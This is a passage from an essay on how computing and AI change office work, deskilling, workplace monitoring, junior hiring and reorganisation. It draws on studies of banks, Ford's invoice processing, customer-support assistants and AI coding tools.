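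Braverman's thesis partly fits what happened to the proof machine operators. The bank divided their job, and the people who now removed staples earned about 5% less than the operators had. But the image balancers, most of them former operators, earned about 10% more, and the fastest typists earned about a third more. The upstairs department contradicts the thesis more directly, because managers there wanted to save labour and did it by broadening jobs and paying more for them.

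Kling and Dunlop (1992), in *Key Controversies About Computerization and White Collar Worklife*, report criticisms that Braverman treated workers as passive and overlooked managers who try to raise productivity by giving staff more responsibility. The clerks who redesigned their own jobs illustrate both criticisms. But one bank is too little evidence to tell how common such managers are, and the vice-president had a particular reason to broaden the jobs, since the upstairs department's mistakes annoyed customers while the downstairs department's work mostly did not reach them.

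Comparing jobs before and after also omits the people who lost out. The bank cut 180 posts upstairs, nearly all held by people with only a high-school education, although so many clerks left each year that it did not have to dismiss anyone. It then looked for recruits who could "see the whole picture", a skill managers found hard to teach, which favoured college graduates. The average job became more skilled, but people with only a high-school education were less likely to get one.

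According to Autor and colleagues, the computer took over tasks that a programmer could fully describe as a series of if-then instructions. It could read a clearly printed amount, but it could not remove a staple or calm an angry customer. Language models can now draft a reply to that customer, but a firm still has to decide how to combine the remaining tasks, as Cabot did.

### Who gets watched

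The fastest typists at Cabot earned their higher pay through a bonus for speed and accuracy, which was easy to work out because the computer now recorded each typist's speed. Shoshana Zuboff's book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) is the best-known account of this side of office computing. She spent five years on the research and observed eight workplaces, including pulp mills and a telephone repair company. Management Today's *I wouldn't bank on IT* (1988) describes two of the others, which were large offices that handled dental insurance claims and transfers of shares.

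Zuboff argued that computers "automate" work by taking over tasks and "informate" it by turning everything a company does into a record that, in principle, everyone there can read. A pulp-mill worker could use such a record to understand the whole process, and a manager could use it to watch the worker. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, she thought informating might prove more valuable than automation, but found that managers were often more concerned with defending their authority. She expected them to use the records for scrutiny in the short term. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reports that she compared this to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which guards could see every prisoner without being seen.

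Paul Attewell argued in "Big Brother and the Sweatshop" (1987) that computer monitoring was less of a change than it seemed, because employers had long been able to monitor clerks. *Electronic monitoring in the workplace* recounts from his work that typewriters had mechanical keystroke counters before 1913, and that telephone companies had timed their operators and listened to their calls since the 1920s. If most offices had not used such methods, the reason was probably not a lack of technology.

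Attewell looked instead at what managers had to gain. As Kling and Dunlop summarise his argument, a manager whose staff handle investments worth millions of dollars would be foolish to save a few thousand on salaries if that led to one bad decision. He contrasts this with groups where labour is the largest expense and no single mistake matters much, so managers benefit from making everyone work as fast as possible. Attewell concluded that managers had strong reasons in principle to watch their staff, but that in the great majority of workplaces practical conditions weighed against using computers to do it.

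Cabot fits his argument well. The bank counted the typists' output because faster typists meant fewer workstations to buy. Upstairs, it wanted clerks to spot connections and suggest improvements, and keystroke counts don't measure either.

Figures from the period can support both sides. *Electronic monitoring in the workplace* cites a 1987 estimate that employers used computer statistics to evaluate six million American office workers, and argues that both the scale of this monitoring and the ease of storing and analysing the results were new. Six million is a lot of people, but it was a minority of office workers. Computers also collected statistics on many millions of others whose employers did not use the data to judge performance. That is roughly what Attewell would have expected, although an employer who keeps such records can start using them at any time.

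Zuboff and Attewell wrote mainly about managers watching subordinates. Kling and Dunlop also describe research by Kling and Suzanne Iacono on stock-control systems in manufacturing firms, where people in one department used the shared records to hold people in another to the rules. At the wholesaler, a storeman who forgets to book out a boiler may hear about it from sales before his own manager notices. Counting only supervisors' reports would miss this kind of monitoring.

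Even where monitoring is common, its effects are hard to isolate. In the 1980s, the computers that timed directory-assistance operators also sent them the next call as soon as the line was free. Any stress the operators felt could have come from being timed, from the pace of the calls or from having no control over that pace. Kling and Dunlop also report the objection that managers who monitor from a distance and read only the figures will not find out why somebody is slow today, which they could do by walking round the office and asking.

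AI weakens one of the practical conditions behind Attewell's conclusion. If each of the wholesaler's telephone staff takes 1,000 calls a month, a supervisor can listen to perhaps five per person, and counting calls would mostly reward people for hanging up quickly. A language model can read transcripts of all 1,000 and mark each for accuracy and politeness. It could do the same for an investment manager's memos, so monitoring could spread to professional work that was never worth measuring in keystrokes. But the marks are useful only if they are right, and a manager whose staff already do good work has little to gain from them. As with the wholesaler's credit model, an employer can also turn a tool that helps staff, such as an assistant that suggests replies, into one that scores them.

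### Novices with an assistant

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an assistant of this kind at a company that provides technical support, and published their results first in 2023 and then in a journal in 2025. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research, describes the first version, which covered 5,179 agents. The assistant suggested replies to support agents as they chatted with customers. With these suggestions, agents resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained the most, and the most skilled or experienced gained little.

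This may be because the software learned the best agents' habits and passed them on to less skilled agents, whose wording in conversations became more like that of skilled agents when they used the assistant. The best agents already had those habits. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found signs that the technology can disrupt top performers' routines.

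Whether this raised or lowered skill depends on what "skill" means. A novice who handles difficult customers well after a month has become more skilled if she has learned from the assistant's suggestions. If she only copies them, the skill is in the software, and the company could easily replace her with another novice. Braverman would have called that deskilling, however good the replies were. She solves the same number of problems with the assistant switched on in both cases, so that number doesn't show whether she has learned.

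The study followed people who already had jobs at one company, so it could measure how much an assistant helps novices, but not how many novices companies will want to hire once they have the assistant.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied the second question using monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They first published their results in August 2025 and have since extended the data to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up or do, and compared employment across age groups. Software development and customer service rank near the top.

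Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Relative to the other occupations, employment in the exposed ones was therefore down 19% since November 2022. A year earlier, it had been down 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

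The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because young workers in exposed jobs became more likely to leave or lose them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Where they mostly use it to help with a task, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures more easily than it replaces knowledge that comes with practice, and that graduates bring mostly the first kind to a first job.

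They say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Interest rates were an early rival explanation, since they rose steeply in 2022 and 2023 and may have reduced hiring most in the technology industry. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that interest rates do not explain why young workers fared so much worse than others, and that the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

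Differences in education are a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap to about 9 points. Allowing for interest rates and home working as well reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. Perhaps graduates have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be harming graduates' prospects because it can supply knowledge that colleges teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect being measured. These data do not show which explanation is right.

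The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and employment in exposed and unexposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that the estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they are calculated. Young people in these occupations do seem to be doing worse, and AI is a plausible cause of some of the decline.

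Data on occupations can't show what individual firms did, and studies of firms have reached different conclusions. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) used the résumés of 65 million American workers and classed firms as adopters if they advertised for people to integrate generative AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), which hosted a seminar on the research, reports that junior employment at adopters fell sharply from early 2023 compared with other firms.

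In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) found the opposite. They matched 21,559 firms' payments to AI suppliers with online career profiles. In the two years after adoption, firms that spent heavily on AI per employee increased their total staff by about 10% and their entry-level staff by 12%. Firms that spent little showed no clear change. The three researchers work for the two companies that supplied the data, one of which, Ramp, processes business spending. They acknowledge that adopters were already larger, more technical and growing faster, so they compared each adopter with similar firms that adopted later. However, a firm may well choose to spend heavily on AI when it expects to expand.

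The two studies may have picked out different firms, since job adverts don't identify companies that only subscribe to an AI service. Heavy users could also be hiring more juniors while the occupation as a whole shrinks. If one support company uses AI to halve its prices and wins its rivals' customers, it will grow and its rivals will stop recruiting. Comparing the companies would then suggest that AI created jobs, even if the rivals cut more posts than the winner added.

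### How help for novices can mean fewer of them

A firm with a fixed amount of work may want fewer workers when they become more productive, so the customer-support results need not contradict the fall in junior hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger include this effect in their explanation for the decline, alongside AI taking over juniors' tasks.

Suppose a support centre answers 6,000 enquiries a day. Its 100 experienced agents answer 30 each, and its 150 novices answer 20 each. An AI assistant raises the novices' rate to 25 and doesn't change the experienced agents' rate. The centre now needs 120 novices to do the work that 150 did. If 30% of the novices leave or are promoted each year, the same rate at which clerks left the upstairs department at Cabot, the centre can get down to 120 without dismissing anyone.

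| | Before | First year with the assistant | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries a novice answers in a day | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Novices who leave or move up | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Novices the centre hires | 45 | 15 | 36 |
| Novices at the end of the year | 150 | 120 | 120 |

Although every novice is better at the job, a school-leaver who applies in the first year has a third of the usual chance of getting it. Most of that drop is temporary, since hiring recovers to 36 a year once the centre has reached its new size. A sudden fall in recruitment can therefore make the permanent loss of jobs look larger than it is. But the ADP gap has widened for more than three years, which is too long for a single adjustment like this one. If AI is responsible, firms must have been adopting it at different times, or finding more uses for it as it improved.

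The result could easily be different. If faster answers attracted 12.5% more enquiries, the centre would need all 150 novices again. If novices became nearly as good as experienced agents, the centre might replace experienced agents with lower-paid beginners, which would increase junior hiring. But the AI might answer the simplest enquiries itself, which are the ones beginners usually start with. The customer-support study also found that fewer agents left once they had the assistant, which is good for them but leaves fewer vacancies for other people.

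### Where the next managers would come from

A support centre usually chooses its team leaders from people who have answered enquiries. Suppose one novice in fifteen can run a team after five years. If the centre cuts its hiring from 45 novices a year to 15, each year's hires will produce one team leader instead of three. The difference won't show for five years, so nobody can tell from 2026 figures whether a shortage is coming.

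The centre could recruit team leaders from other firms, but only if those firms have kept training beginners. Each firm has an incentive to leave the training to others, because a junior trained at its expense can leave for a competitor. If most firms do this, experienced people become scarce and their pay rises. Training then looks worthwhile again, but the new trainees will not be ready for several years.

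If the AI assistant teaches novices what the best agents do, they may be ready to lead a team after three years instead of five. It will teach them less of what nobody has written down, such as how to tell which of two colleagues is right about a customer. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that experienced workers are keeping their jobs because of knowledge like this, firms are cutting back on the jobs in which people acquire it while still depending on those who have it. The centre might also need fewer team leaders, since it has fewer novices to supervise.

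However, the number of entry-level posts is a poor guide to how many managers they will produce. Cabot's upstairs department had hundreds of these posts before 1994, and clerks who stayed for years learned one task thoroughly but knew little about the work outside it. After the reorganisation there were 180 fewer posts, but each clerk saw every problem on an account and had to work out how the problems were connected, which is much better preparation for running the department. A firm that lets AI answer the simple enquiries could give the difficult ones to a smaller group of beginners, with an experienced agent beside them. The firm would have to accept that the beginners would be slow for the first few months, when having an AI assistant write their replies would seem the better choice.

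## Reorganisation and the delay before benefits appear

At Cabot, reorganising the upstairs department eliminated twice as many jobs as the cheque images did. Many firms buy the technology without reorganising. Complementary changes are changes to jobs, training or procedures without which a technology yields little. They cost money and take time, which may explain why a firm can use a database or an AI tool for years before its profits rise. People can also use the need for these changes to excuse a tool that was never worth much.

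Suppose a branch manager at the plumbing wholesaler wants to give a builder more than £5,000 of credit and fills in a form for the regional manager. The form waits two days, and then the regional manager spends ten minutes on the telephone to accounts, checking the builder's payments. A shared database replaces the call with a one-minute search, but the builder still waits two days. If the firm also lets branches check the database and approve any builder who has paid on time for a year, most requests no longer need a form or the two-day wait.

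Michael Hammer, an American management consultant, made this argument famous. In *Reengineering Work* (1990), he complained that companies used computers to speed up procedures they should have abolished. He mentioned an insurer that took 22 days to process an application but worked on it for only 17 minutes, so faster computers could have saved at most 17 minutes per application.

### Ford's invoices

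In the early 1980s, Ford's accounts payable department in North America employed more than 500 people. The purchasing department sent them a copy of each order, the staff who took delivery sent a record of what had arrived, and the supplier sent an invoice. Before paying, a clerk had to check that 14 items of data agreed across the three documents. Clerks spent most of their time on mismatches, holding up payment and finding out the cause.

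Ford's managers first planned to streamline this work and install new computers, which they thought would cut the department by about 20%, to 400 people. Then they looked at Mazda, which had five people doing the same job. Even allowing for Mazda's smaller size, they reckoned their own department was five times as big as it should be.

Under the procedure Ford adopted instead, purchasing entered each order in a shared database and sent no copies to anyone. When goods arrived, a clerk at the loading dock looked for a matching order and sent the goods back if there wasn't one. Otherwise the clerk accepted them and recorded the delivery, and the computer compared three items (the part number, the unit of measure and the supplier's code) and prepared a cheque. Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices. Its unwritten rule had been to pay when it received the invoice, and now it paid when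 it received the goods.

The new rule depended on the database, because with paper records every dock would have needed an up-to-date copy of every outstanding order. But the database would have achieved much less without the new rule, because clerks would still have had to reconcile invoices on a screen.

Hammer reports that Ford cut staff by 75% where it introduced the procedure. If that had applied to the whole department, about 125 people would have remained, compared with 400 under the original plan. He does not say how many jobs Ford actually cut. Some of the work moved to other people. Dock clerks had to learn to use terminals and decide whether to accept a delivery, and purchasing staff had to record where to send the cheque. A count of accounts payable staff leaves out any extra time this took. At least one supplier kept printing invoices because its own accounts were built around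 them, then threw them away.

### One person for a whole application

Hammer's other main example is Mutual Benefit Life, an American insurer where an application could pass through 30 steps and 19 people in five departments. The company replaced this chain with case managers, who each handled an application from arrival to the issue of the policy. A case manager could do this because a workstation gave access to the company's computer systems and ran an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. For difficult cases, the case manager could consult a senior underwriter or a doctor but remained in charge. In terms of the knowledge hierarchy, the company had made answers easy enough to find that one generalist could settle most cases.

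MIT Sloan Management Review's *Case Management and the Integration of Labor* describes the same reorganisation with rather different figures.

| | Hammer | MIT Sloan Management Review |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before | Up to 30 | 40 |
| Divisions of the company involved | 5 departments | 12 functions |
| People involved | 19 people | 80 jobs |
| Time before | Typically 5 to 25 days | 22 days on average |
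| Time after | 2 to 5 days on average | 2 to 6 days |
| Other gains | 100 field office posts cut, and case managers able to handle over twice the old volume | Costs down by more than 40% |

The two accounts may have counted different things, since one refers to "functions" and the other to "departments". In both accounts, applications went through much faster after the change, but they differ on how bad the old process was, and the claim of a dramatic improvement depends on that.

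The company failed a year after Hammer's article appeared. The New Jersey Department of Banking and Insurance's *Inquiry to Mutual Benefit Life Insurance Company* records that the state took it under supervision on 16 July 1991. It was the largest insurer regulators had ever seized, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mutual Benefit Was Victim of Panic* (1991), and pension funds had just withdrawn $400 million. MIT Sloan Management Review attributes the failure to the company's property investments and says that case management was working well before new business fell. That is plausible, but it also means a great improvement in one process made no visible difference to whether the firm survived.

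### Who was telling the stories

Hammer ran a consulting firm that sold advice on information technology, and he based the article partly on work with another consultancy, the Index Group. Index's researchers had been collecting stories of redesigned work, including Ford's, and according to strategy+business, Hammer and his colleagues saw these stories as the foundation of a new consulting practice. In its retelling of the Ford story, the magazine reports that the company eliminated three-quarters of its accounts payable staff, but leaves out Hammer's qualification that this happened only where the new procedure applied. The magazine's figure does not come from a second count of the jobs.

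Pruijt (1998), in *Multiple personalities*, points out that Ford had carried out its redesign as "total quality management", a different management movement, before Hammer and his co-author James Champy relabelled it. Ford's experience therefore supports redesigning a procedure around a database, but it doesn't show that a firm needs Hammer's method of starting from nothing under orders from the top. Pruijt also cites Hammer and Champy's own estimate that 50 to 70% of such efforts fail. At the delivery company UPS, a redesign that sped up rounds and increased supervision cut out the conversations with drivers that customers valued. UPS later hired more drivers and gave them more time.

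In *The Hocus-Pocus of Reengineering*, the consultant Paul Strassmann (1994) attacked reengineering as violent. He wanted employees to chart their own procedures and remove steps one at a time. His example is a government agency that spent $10.05 to issue each pay cheque, while a local company spent $1.67. The agency's staff could discover from their own charts that the controller could approve cheques in advance and never need to see them. Strassmann had his own approach to promote, but his example too involves removing a step rather than speeding it up.

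Technology can help without much redesign. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that when the American tax authority built a computer system to track overdue taxes, collections improved dramatically with fewer staff and offices. However, morale fell and more people left until teams began handling whole cases. By contrast, several banks gave tellers a combined record of each customer's accounts but did not let them represent all of the bank's products, so the tellers sold few additional ones.

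### Evidence from firms, police and factories

Success stories alone can't show how often redesign works or how much difference it makes. Economists test whether technology and reorganisation complement each other by comparing organisations that have one, both or neither. Suppose output per worker is 100 with neither, 101 with computers alone, 101 with reorganisation alone and 106 with both. The separate gains add up to 2, so the other 4 come from combining them.

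Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt (2002) applied this reasoning to roughly 300 large American firms. They matched a mid-1990s survey of skills and work organisation to records of the firms' computers and output from 1987 onwards. Firms with more computing tended to have better-educated staff and to give more decisions to individuals and teams, and computing contributed more to output in firms that worked this way. But the survey recorded each firm's organisation only once, so the researchers could not tell whether firms reorganised because of their computers. Well-run firms may also have been more likely both to invest in computers and to work this way.

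Luis Garicano and Paul Heaton (2010) followed American police departments from 1987 to 2003. Computing alone made no clear difference to crime rates or the share of crimes solved. It was associated with better results in departments that also used management practices like those of Compstat, the New York system in which senior officers regularly question local commanders about recent crime in their areas. A map of burglaries is of little use if nobody has to act on it. Crime figures are an imperfect measure, though, because a department with better computers may record more of the crimes that people report.

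The largest study concerns predictive analytics, which Labro and colleagues had linked to less authority for plant managers. In *The Power of Prediction*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey more than 30,000 manufacturing plants, which were legally required to reply. The survey asked plants about 2015 and asked them to recall 2010. Plants that used predictive analytics were 1 to 3% more productive than similar plants that did not, or $464,000 to $918,000 more in sales from the same inputs.

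Plants gained practically nothing from analytics unless they had at least one of three complements: a large stock of information technology built up over time, a well-educated workforce, or a production process designed for steady, efficient flow instead of flexibility. Productivity rose only after plants adopted analytics, and the result held when the researchers used government demands for data as an outside push towards adoption. This is better evidence of cause than either of the earlier studies offered.

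In their June 2021 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the average plant relied on predictive analytics only slightly more than once a year. A forecast that managers consult so rarely would have to be very useful to raise a plant's productivity by 1%. Some of the gain may therefore come from other things those plants were doing with their data, although the researchers allowed for many other management practices. They also list managers' ability to interpret and respond to information as a fourth complement.

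Given time, firms can buy computers and train or recruit staff, but they can't easily redesign a factory that makes short runs of many products. Such a plant may never see the gains from analytics, so calling this a delay would be misleading.

### Steam shafts and the J-curve

Paul David's 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" describes the best-known historical example of such a delay. Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories. They supplied about half by 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose sharply only in the decade after that.

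In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and builders stacked the floors to keep the shafts short. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. An owner whose steam plant still ran well had good reason to wait until it wore out before switching.

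Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) also described a measurement problem, which they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose the wholesaler has 100 staff who together add £10 million of value a year, and it takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to redesign procedures around a new system.

| | Staff | Value added | Measured output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | £10.0m | £100,000 |
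| Year of redesign | 100 | £9.0m | £90,000 |
| Each later year | 100 | £10.5m | £105,000 |

Measured productivity drops by 10% in the year of redesign because statisticians do not count the firm's valuable new procedures as output. It then rises above its starting level, so a graph of it looks like a J. The later figures overstate the firm's productivity because they include the extra output from the procedures without counting the procedures as capital. The firm recovers its £1 million loss after two years of extra output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would make American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% higher than the official figure.

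They inferred that investment largely from share prices, though, and investors can be wrong. A more general objection is that anyone selling a disappointing technology can say the benefits are still on their way. The seller can attribute a fall in productivity to the J-curve, and a lack of change to firms not having reorganised yet. Electrification is a tempting precedent because we know it succeeded, but there are no histories of delayed benefits from machines that proved useless. A factory owner in 1900 could not have told from the productivity figures alone whether the machine he had bought would prove useful.

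### AI use and company profits

Surveys of AI in 2026 find the same gap between use and results. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among those who use AI in their jobs, 80% said it had improved their productivity, but only 37% of respondents said it had added to their organisation's operating profit. That share was down from 39% the previous year, as the Belfer Center notes, even though the share of organisations rolling out AI widely had risen from 38% to 44%.

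Firms that already reported a profit from AI may be earning more from it than before, even though their share has not grown. But the share of "high performers", firms that credit AI with at least 5% of profit and call its impact significant, also stayed flat, at about 6%.

Nearly three-quarters of the high performers said they had fundamentally redesigned their workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Tinkoff and colleagues conclude that redesign helps distinguish the successful firms. The survey had 92 high performers and 1,429 others, so roughly 69 high performers and 357 others reported a redesign. About 16% of those who reported a redesign were therefore high performers, compared with about 2% of everyone else, but most of those who reported a redesign did not report high performance. The same people judged both the redesign and its results, and McKinsey, like Hammer,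 sells help with redesign.

### More code than finished software

The mechanism is easier to study in software, because programmers' tools record every stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Yet the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, meaning finished versions for people to use, rose by only 30%.

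The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. As Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, agents that work alone can't release software themselves, and the researchers did not estimate their effect on releases. Comparing 140% with 30% is fairer, and the gap is still wide.

A gap of this size can arise when AI speeds up only one stage of the work. Suppose a release takes ten days, four for writing code and six for reviewing, testing and releasing it. If AI makes the writing 2.4 times as fast, those four days shrink to about 1.7 and the whole release takes 7.7, so the team can release 30% more often. Even if writing code took no time, the team could release only 67% more often, because the other six days would remain. Demirer and colleagues likewise attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, and estimate that AI can't easily substitute for human effort there.

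Speeding up the other six days might still not be enough. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not. If nobody wants the extra apps, a firm gains little by releasing them sooner.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a single company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

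AI accounts for at least part of that. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, allowed for changes that affected everybody, and estimated that AI had raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.5 times to the full doubling, since AI may have caused some of those changes. The gain was about 44% in newer codebases. In those created before 2022 it was 12%, which was not statistically significant.

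Reviewers then came under pressure, because the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The company responded with a complementary change and let software do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Ford could stop matching invoices because a clerk at the dock now checked the goods. It is less certain that the software company's automated review is as good a replacement. Reassuringly, developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, but code can become harder to maintain long before anyone has to reverse it.

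### Telling a delay from a small effect

He and his colleagues compare the company's ten-month delay with the lag between computers and productivity from the 1970s to the 1990s. If the delay came from learning, developers should have improved steadily after they started using AI, but their average output was 1.32 times its earlier level after three months, 1.27 times after six and 1.41 times after nine. The heaviest users' output rose to about three times its earlier level, while light users gained nothing. But productive developers may use AI more because they have more work to put through it. Much of the ten months may have been the time it took for people to start using the tools and for better tools to arrive.

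One useful way to check whether benefits are merely delayed is to compare similar firms, at the same date, by how long they have used AI. If the benefits take time to appear, firms that adopted AI in 2023 should by now be ahead of those that adopted it in 2025. If they are not, waiting longer is unlikely to help the newer adopters.

The J-curve dips because a firm is paying for reorganisation, including training and the weeks that staff spend on new procedures. A firm that has only bought subscriptions has not made this hidden investment, so it has no reason to expect a later return on it. According to McKinsey's figures, most firms have yet to redesign their work, so their flat profits are little evidence of what would happen if they did.

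The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a small effect for a different reason. Fortune reports his estimate that AI will make only 4.6% of tasks in the American economy more efficient. If those tasks made up 4.6% of costs and AI halved the cost of each, total costs would fall by 2.3%, however well firms reorganised. The estimate depends on which tasks AI can do, and AI agents have taken on many since he made it. He agrees that organisations must adjust to benefit from any technology, so he disagrees with the optimists mainly about how large the gains will be. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas thought in March 2026 that gains from AI were beginning to show in national figures. Those figures also reflect everything else that happens in an economy, and they don't show whether the firms that reorganised were the ones that gained.

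A firm can run its own test by writing down in advance what should change and when. The wholesaler might predict that six months after it gives branches the credit tool and the authority to act on it, the share of applications that go to a regional manager will have fallen from 40% to 10%. It might also predict that after eighteen months it will be selling more without more bad debts. If the share hasn't fallen after six months, the reorganisation has not really happened, and the firm has learned nothing about what the tool is worth. If the share has fallen but sales and bad debts have not improved after eighteen months, the firm did reorganise but gained little from it.

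## Does the argument from databases to AI hold?

A firm that has not yet bought an AI tool can't test it on its own branches, so it has to forecast from what happened to other firms with other technology. Anyone who takes databases as the guide relies on four premises:

1. Databases changed the structure of organisations.
2. They did so by lowering the cost of information.
3. AI decision tools lower the same costs.
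4. No difference between databases and AI cancels the inference.

If all four are true, AI should change organisations in much the same ways as databases did. The fourth is the hardest to establish, because nobody can list every difference in advance.

### What makes an analogy reliable

An argument from analogy infers something about an unfamiliar case from a familiar one. Having many similarities between the cases does not make the argument strong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), "has the same colour as" and "has the same length as" follow the same logical rules, but the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups is no reason to expect lines of one length to do so.

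In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set three requirements for analogies in science. First, the two cases must have observable similarities. Second, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature one wants to infer, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the new case. Third, the new case must not lack anything essential to how the familiar one works. For example, physicists used the flow of fluids as a model for the conduction of heat. Hesse thought this analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

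The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers these requirements too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin noted that lightning shared twelve properties with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted from this that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, though he knew of no cause connecting those properties with the attraction. What counts as essential also depends on the conclusion. AI's ability to act hardly affects a forecast that departments will quarrel over data, but it matters a great deal to a forecast about jobs.

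Hesse's questions about causes and essential differences are still the right ones to ask. If firms that installed databases became flatter for some unrelated reason, their experience gives no grounds for expecting AI to make firms flatter.

### What caused the changes

The evidence supports only a weak version of the first premise. Studies differed even on whether computers added or removed middle managers. There is better evidence that shared records changed who controlled data, who made decisions and what clerks did. The history of databases therefore gives some reason to expect AI to shift authority and tasks, but little reason to expect it to remove a particular number of ranks.

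The second premise concerns why organisations change when they adopt computers. Markus and Robey (1988), in *Information Technology and Organizational Change*, distinguished three beliefs about this, each of which would allow a different kind of forecast about AI.

| Belief about the cause | What a forecaster has to know | What one could forecast about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technology drives structure | What the tool does | Much the same change in every firm that adopts it |
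| Managers choose the structure they want | What the managers want, and whether they control the tool | Different changes in different firms, each close to the managers' plan |
| Structure emerges from the interaction of people and events | How each group will react, and what it is able to block | A range of outcomes, with early signs of each |

The two plants at JHM received the same production system, but only one used it willingly, which counts against the belief that technology drives structure. On average, though, plant managers had more autonomy in firms with ERP and less in firms with data networks, so technology did make some difference. A forecast about the average of several hundred firms can therefore be sound even if it is useless for predicting what will happen in any one of them.

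Managers' choices explain more of the differences between firms. In American city governments, for example, the link between computing and the number of middle managers depended on how centralised authority was. But managers often failed to get what they planned, as Golden Triangle's corporate accountants and the promoters of the total system found.

The emergent view fits these cases best. *Re-examining the causal structure of information technology impact research* (2008) describes Markus and Robey's complaint that most researchers had neglected this view, although it could account for contradictory findings. That flexibility is also its weakness, because a theory that can explain any result afterwards can't predict one. To be useful, it has to specify in advance which reaction would lead to which outcome. For example, branch managers will probably keep control of their lending if they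 can choose what goes into a credit tool, and lose it if the tool reads bank feeds directly.

So the second premise needs amending. Easier access to information made new structures practical, as when Ford stopped matching invoices, but managers chose which to adopt, under pressure from tariffs, deregulation and one another. A forecast about AI based only on easier access to information leaves out who controls the tool and what they want from it.

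### The cost of checking

AI saves effort in the same two ways that databases did. A clerk can ask an assistant what a policy covers instead of searching the manual, and a director can read a summary instead of telephoning nine branches. But AI also creates checking work that shared records largely avoided. Correcting a shared record once corrects it for everybody, whereas an AI tool produces a new recommendation for each case, and somebody may have to check each one.

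The theory in *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) centres on the cost of maintaining connections between programs. If 20 programs all connect directly to one another, a firm has 190 connections to maintain, compared with 20 if each program connects to a common standard. Klein and Wieczorek expect AI agents to bring this saving to whole businesses, so that a firm could buy much of its work from small specialist suppliers. Shared databases already made a similar saving by letting each program connect to the DBMS instead of to every other department's files.

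Checking costs grow with the number of tasks instead. In Klein and Wieczorek's model, the new arrangement lasts only if the cost of checking a task rises more slowly than the number of agents involved in it. If a claim that passes through two agents takes two minutes to check, one that passes through four must take less than four minutes. Where errors combine, it could take ten, because the checker has to work out which agent's error caused the others. In that case, they expect firms to centralise again. They have founded a company that builds this kind of infrastructure, and they offer the saving as a hypothesis to test. The third premise is only half established until somebody measures checking costs in real firms.

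### Judgement as well as records

An AI tool supplies part of the judgement as well as the facts, so both a new clerk and a head office that has never dealt with the customer can use it.

The best reply is that the difference between databases and AI is one of degree. Judgement is another thing people pay for, and credit scores made it cheaper decades ago.

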